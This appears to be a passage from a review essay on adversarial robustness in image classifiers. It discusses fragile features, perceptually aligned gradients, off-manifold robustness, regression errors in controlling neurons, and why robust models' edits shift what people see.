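In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also repeated an attempt to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. They replaced each picture with an unrelated one, altered until the last internal stage of a robust model responded to it almost as it did to the original. A network trained normally on these replacements had 42.2% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard model. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The new network had gone back to using fragile features.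 Crawford and colleagues concluded that features depend on how a network processes a picture, so cleaning the training pictures is not enough.

They mainly argue that some attacks don't use fragile features. They compared each attacked network with four copies trained from different random starts. If a perturbation changed the network's answer but hardly affected the copies, they called it an "adversarial bug", meaning a flaw specific to one set of weights. For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, about 64% of successful perturbations with a budget of 1/255 had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, almost none did, evidently because larger budgets let the attack alter features that all the copies use.

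The standard model's edits in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues probably relied mostly on fragile features too. The edits also fooled the surrogate model, so they didn't only exploit weaknesses specific to one network. People barely reacted to them, which suggests that human vision makes little use of these features.

### An illustration with two features

An invented example shows how a gradient can follow a feature that nobody sees. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes two equally common categories using two independent, normally distributed features. Both features are measured in the units of the ℓ2 norm, so an edit of length 1 can change either feature by 1.

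The visible feature, such as the length of an ear, has a gap of 10 between the category averages and a variance of 25. The faint feature, such as a pixel pattern too weak to notice, has a gap of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0025. The faint feature is the better predictor because its category averages are four standard deviations apart, compared with two for the visible feature.

The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its gap divided by its variance:

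visible feature: 10 / 25 = 0.4

faint feature: 0.2 / 0.0025 = 80

The score is the weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is these weights and points almost entirely along the faint feature. An edit of length 0.25 is enough to move an average member of one category to the other category's average score. It changes the ear by about 0.001, and a person still sees the same animal.

Adding 1 to each variance serves as a stand-in for robust training. The weights become 10 / 26, or about 0.38, and 0.2 / 1.0025, or about 0.20. The same shift in score now requires an edit of length 9, which changes the ear by about 8, most of the gap between the categories.

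| | Original variances | 1 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the visible feature | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Weight on the faint feature | 80 | 0.20 |
| Change in the visible feature from an edit of length 3 | 0.015 | 2.7 |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the category averages | 89° | 26° |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 98.7% | 84.4% |

The example also reproduces the cost of adversarial training, since the classifier gives up most of the benefit of its best predictor.

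Adding 1 is a simplification, but it has a basis in a theorem. Ilyas and colleagues studied two normally distributed categories and proved that robust training keeps the category averages and blends the variances with a constant. For independent features, it replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ tends to shrink as the training budget grows. With λ = 1, the weights in the example would be 0.37 and 0.19, very close to the simpler version. They also proved that the worst-case angle between the gradient and the line joining the averages can be smaller after robust training. The formula holds only up to some budget, and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

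Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect. Noise with an ℓ2 norm of 3 spreads over 150,528 directions, so it adds only 3² / 150,528, or about 0.00006, to each variance. The weights would then be 0.4 and 78, and the gradient would still follow the faint feature. Adding 1 to every variance would take noise with a norm of 388, the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture. An attacker can instead put the full norm of 3 into the faint feature, moving it by 15 times the gap between the categories. This fits the finding by Feather and colleagues that training with random perturbations did not make metamers easier to recognise.

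Many faint patterns in a photograph can together predict its category better than one clear feature, such as an ear. Tsipras and colleagues showed how this can happen with a mathematical example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In the example, one clear feature takes the value +1 or −1 and gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of d other features has a variance of 1 and an average that differs only slightly between the two categories, at +3/√d for one and −3/√d for the other. Averaging all d of these features gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

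If d were 150,528, an attacker could reverse all the weak features by changing each one by about 0.015. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy in this setting is at most 19% accurate under such an attack. The most accurate classifier is therefore fragile, however much training data it has.

### Gradients with recognisable structure

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the gradients of real networks as pictures, only rescaling and clipping them. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice.

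The researchers then let the perturbations grow far beyond the training budget. In their ImageNet experiments, which used the same nine animal groups that Gaziv and colleagues later chose, they trained the models with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and made the large perturbations with a budget of 40. The resulting images often looked to the researchers like members of another category. They also noted that changes this large can alter what a picture shows, which is close to the later objection that a robust model's edits draw a new object.

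*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes the work that followed. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to generate simple pictures by repeatedly following its gradient towards a category, though the network had learned only to classify. Kaur and colleagues introduced the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for gradients whose pixel patterns resemble features people recognise. They also found such gradients in classifiers that average their answers over many noisy copies of a picture, a method called randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only way to produce them.

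*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured part of this difference by correlating the strength of the gradient at each pixel with the picture's edges. The correlation was about +0.56 for robust models and −0.45 for standard ones. Training a network to align its gradients with edges also made it more robust. Ganz and colleagues had earlier found that training for perceptually aligned gradients can increase robustness. Robustness and recognisable gradients seem to promote each other, so the gradients are probably more than a by-product of adversarial training.

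### Directions that lead to natural pictures

Most lists of 150,528 pixel values look like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all such lists, and researchers often model them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small step along the surface produces another plausible picture, perhaps with a slightly longer ear, while a step at right angles to the surface adds unnatural speckle or ripples.

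Srinivas and colleagues used this idea to explain perceptually aligned gradients. Let f(x) be a network's score for one category, u some random noise, and u_off the part of the noise at right angles to the manifold. Let P∇f(x) be the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. Their two definitions set upper limits on these ratios:

off-manifold robustness: E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

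on-manifold gradient alignment: ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

E is the average over the noise. The top ratio is the share of the network's reaction to noise that comes from the unnatural part of the noise. The other ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. For a gradient in a random direction, this share would be close to 1, because nearly all directions lead off the manifold.

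For normally distributed noise, the two ratios provably become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. Tiny noise u changes the score f(x) by approximately ∇f(x) · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average square of that change is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². For off-manifold noise, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves the gradient ratio.

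If a network ignores unnatural changes, its gradient must point towards natural ones. This would explain why the first small step of a robust model's edit makes a dog look a little more like a crab without adding meaningless texture. The theorem covers only that first step. A budget of 30 is far from the small-noise limit, and extending the theorem to larger noise would require assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves. Recomputing the gradient at every step may keep the edit near the manifold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

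Adversarial training lets the attacker change an image in any direction, so it is not obvious why it should favour off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network is also trained to label images correctly. A network that ignores changes along the manifold has more trouble telling real dogs from real frogs, but it can ignore changes off the manifold without losing accuracy on real images. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first. They support this argument with experiments but acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved it for real networks.

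A second theorem, by Srinivas and colleagues, concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the exact probability of every picture in each category. Its gradient points along the manifold and is zero on "distractors", the parts of the picture unrelated to the label. If backgrounds don't differ between cats and dogs, for example, the background contributes nothing to the gradient. With many diverse categories, it may not be possible to separate distractors from the rest of the picture, because backgrounds then carry information about the label too. The theorem may therefore not apply to a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

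This theorem seems to contradict the example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the most accurate classifier is fragile. The results probably differ because the two teams describe the data differently. Srinivas and colleagues use a slightly noisy version of the distribution of pictures, because the exact one is undefined off the manifold. Noise hides faint features, so the best classifier for noisy pictures relies on them less. In the two-feature example, adding noise with variance 1 would change the optimal weights from 0.4 and 80 to 0.38 and 0.20.

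### Weak, aligned and excessive robustness

To test the theory, Srinivas and colleagues trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training and other robust methods at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and measured how strongly each classifier reacted to noise along the manifold and off it. They also used LPIPS, the network-based measure of visual difference, to compare each classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned which changes make a noisy picture more natural.

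The results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness:** the classifier is accurate but still reacts strongly to off-manifold noise, and its gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** off-manifold sensitivity has dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, accuracy is still good, and the gradients most resemble those of the diffusion model.
- **Excessive robustness:** the classifier also ignores changes along the manifold. Accuracy falls steeply and the gradients become less natural.

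In the experiments on people, edits from the model with a training budget of 3 generally worked better than those from the models trained at 1 or 10. Each budget may roughly correspond to one regime. The two-feature example can't explain the decline at 10, because adding more to each variance always shifts more of the gradient to the visible feature. Excessive robustness could explain it, because an excessively robust network can lose sensitivity to differences people see.

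A model's training budget may not reliably show which regime it is in. Srinivas and colleagues observed the excessive regime on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. In full-size ImageNet models, like those in the experiments on people, gradients kept becoming more natural as the training budget grew. At the budget of 30, the model trained at 10 also steered people about as well as the one trained at 3, so its gradients were clearly still useful. Measuring the guide models' on- and off-manifold sensitivity would be a much better test than inferring their regimes from their training budgets.

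### Good predictions, poor directions

The recordings from monkeys also showed that networks that predict neurons about equally well differ greatly in how well they control those neurons. Wang and colleagues explain this difference with linear regression, the usual way to fit a network's features to recorded responses.

A fitted model predicts the response to a picture as w · x, where x lists the picture's features and w their weights. Predicting responses to natural pictures only requires w · x to be accurate for those pictures, whereas controlling the response means editing a picture in the direction of w. If a feature hardly varies among natural pictures, a large error in its weight barely affects the predictions but can completely change the direction of the edit.

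The two features from the earlier illustration show how large the gap can be. Suppose a neuron responds only to the visible feature, with a weight of 1. The fitted model gets this weight right but gives the faint feature a weight of 10 instead of 0. Across photographs, this error adds only 10² × 0.0025 = 0.25 to the predictions' variance of 25, so predictions and true responses still correlate at 0.995.

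An edit of length 3 along the model's gradient goes almost entirely into the faint feature. The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by about 30, but it rises by 0.3. The same model can still correctly predict the effect of another network's edit. If that edit changes only the visible feature, by 3, the model's prediction and the neuron's response both rise by 3. This matches the finding that some models that failed at control could still predict which other images would work.

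According to Wang and colleagues, fine patterns of high spatial frequency vary least among natural images, so regression constrains the weights on them poorly. They use random matrix theory to predict which weights will have the largest errors, given the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the recordings. They published this work as a conference abstract, which describes the argument but doesn't include a numerical test of the predictions.

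Ilyas and colleagues also explain why gradients follow faint features, but in their account a fragile feature has a large weight because it helps predict the label. In the regression account, the large weight is a mistake that natural photographs don't correct. A standard classifier's edits could fail on people for either reason, and the experiments on category reports don't distinguish between them.

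### Smoothness and spatial frequency

Robust models make smoother edits, and people see coarse changes better than fine grain. This smoothness probably contributes to the effect, but it isn't enough to explain it. Feather and colleagues found that smoothing a standard network's metamers improved human recognition less than adversarial training did. Blending a second photograph into an image also adds coarse structure, but it did not steer people's reports.

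Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether spatial frequency explains robustness itself. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across a picture, low for broad shapes and high for fine texture. They studied networks trained to label pictures while also matching human brain activity, which makes networks more resistant to attack. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated strongly with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per picture (rank correlation 0.87) and between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98). People need the second band to recognise objects.

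The team trained new networks to rely on these bands directly. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions that kept only the chosen band intact and scrambled the structure at other frequencies. Relying more on the 28-to-56 band made networks less robust. Relying more on low frequencies helped slightly at best, even though it shifted the networks' frequency use much further than brain training had. Relying more on both bands also reduced robustness.

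So the strong correlations did not reflect a simple cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that learning more brain-like representations causes the shift in frequency. Their result weakens the idea that adversarial training works only by making networks ignore fine detail, but they didn't test adversarially trained networks or use their networks to edit pictures for people. A more direct experiment would be to blur the standard model's perturbations, rescale them to a budget of 30 and check whether people's reports changed.

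### Learning from blurred and noisy pictures

People learn to see under much worse conditions than ImageNet provides, with objects out of focus, in dim light or partly hidden. Tong and Jang propose in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (2026) that this experience makes human vision robust, and that networks trained under similar conditions should become more human-like. They suggest that blur in particular encourages reliance on overall shape rather than local texture.

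Several experiments support the proposal:

- In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of degraded picture, including several kinds of noise that the networks had not trained on.
- Jeon, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Training convolutional neural networks with blurry images*, found that people recognised metamers from blur-trained networks better than those from networks trained on clear pictures.
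- Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, showed people pictures that slowly emerged from blur or noise. Networks trained on degraded pictures matched the points at which people recognised the objects better than standard networks did.
- *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a training sequence modelled on how children's vision develops made networks more resistant to several adversarial attacks.

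The metamer result is the most relevant because it concerns synthetic pictures shown to people. It means that other kinds of training besides adversarial training can bring a network's features closer to human ones. It doesn't establish that edits made with a blur-trained network's gradients would change which category people report seeing.

Training a network on images degraded by noise or blur may have the same effect. Strong noise hides faint features and blur removes fine ones, so the network has to rely on the features that survive. Parde and colleagues found that networks trained on milder noise were much less robust, as would be expected from the calculation for noise of size 3. The human visual system also blurs fine patterns and responds somewhat variably to the same picture, which could be why it makes little use of fragile features.

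### The size of a network's categories

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different geometric explanation. They considered all the pictures that a network assigns to a category with a probability above 0.9. To sample them, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then estimated the number of directions in which the samples varied with the participation ratio:

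(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here each λ is the variance along one of the samples' main directions of variation. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a line, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction.

In a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a category effectively filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single category filled about 20. If the network's "crab" category fills so much of the space, part of it will be very close to any photograph of a dog, and the gradient can lead there without producing anything that looks like a crab. Across 18 networks, those whose categories had fewer dimensions tended to be more robust.

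The comparison with people is less certain, because photographs of dogs are only some of the pictures that people would call dogs. People still named animals correctly when random noise of size 30 was added, so human categories also include images a short distance from a photograph in every direction. The samples may also remain close to the noise they started from, and the high ratio would then partly reflect that noise.

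The account fits the evidence that standard networks confidently classify noise, but doesn't fully explain the edits that work. Salvatore and colleagues found that even in the most robust networks, categories have far more dimensions than sets of photographs do. Yet robust networks can guide edits that change people's answers. The direction of the gradient near a photograph probably matters more for these edits than the total size of the category.

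### Proved, measured and conjectured

The theories have very different kinds of support, and none of the theorems includes a human observer.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Robust training shifts weight away from faint features | Proved for two normally distributed categories |
| Off-manifold robustness is equivalent to on-manifold gradients | Proved in the limit of very small noise |
| Networks can learn real categories from perturbations alone | Measured, and repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
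| Stronger robust training first reduces off-manifold sensitivity | Measured on CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial training generally causes this in large networks | Conjectured, with a supporting argument |
| Regression errors explain why some models control neurons poorly | Conjectured from a simplified linear theory |
| On-manifold gradients are the reason edits work on people | Conjectured |

The last conjecture requires more than a natural-looking gradient, because following one can produce plausible pictures by changing something people don't use to name an animal, such as the lighting. But Reznik and colleagues argue that edits can transfer even if the features that survive robust training only partly match the ones people use. If they are right, the theory only has to explain that partial match.

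Training a guide model on images with strong random noise, instead of adversarial examples, could test the conjecture. Srinivas and colleagues found that randomised smoothing also produces off-manifold robustness and recognisable gradients. If those properties make edits effective, then edits from a model trained with strong enough noise should also change the categories people report. If these edits failed at the same pixel budget, even though the model's gradients looked similarly natural, adversarial training would have to contribute something that the theory leaves out.
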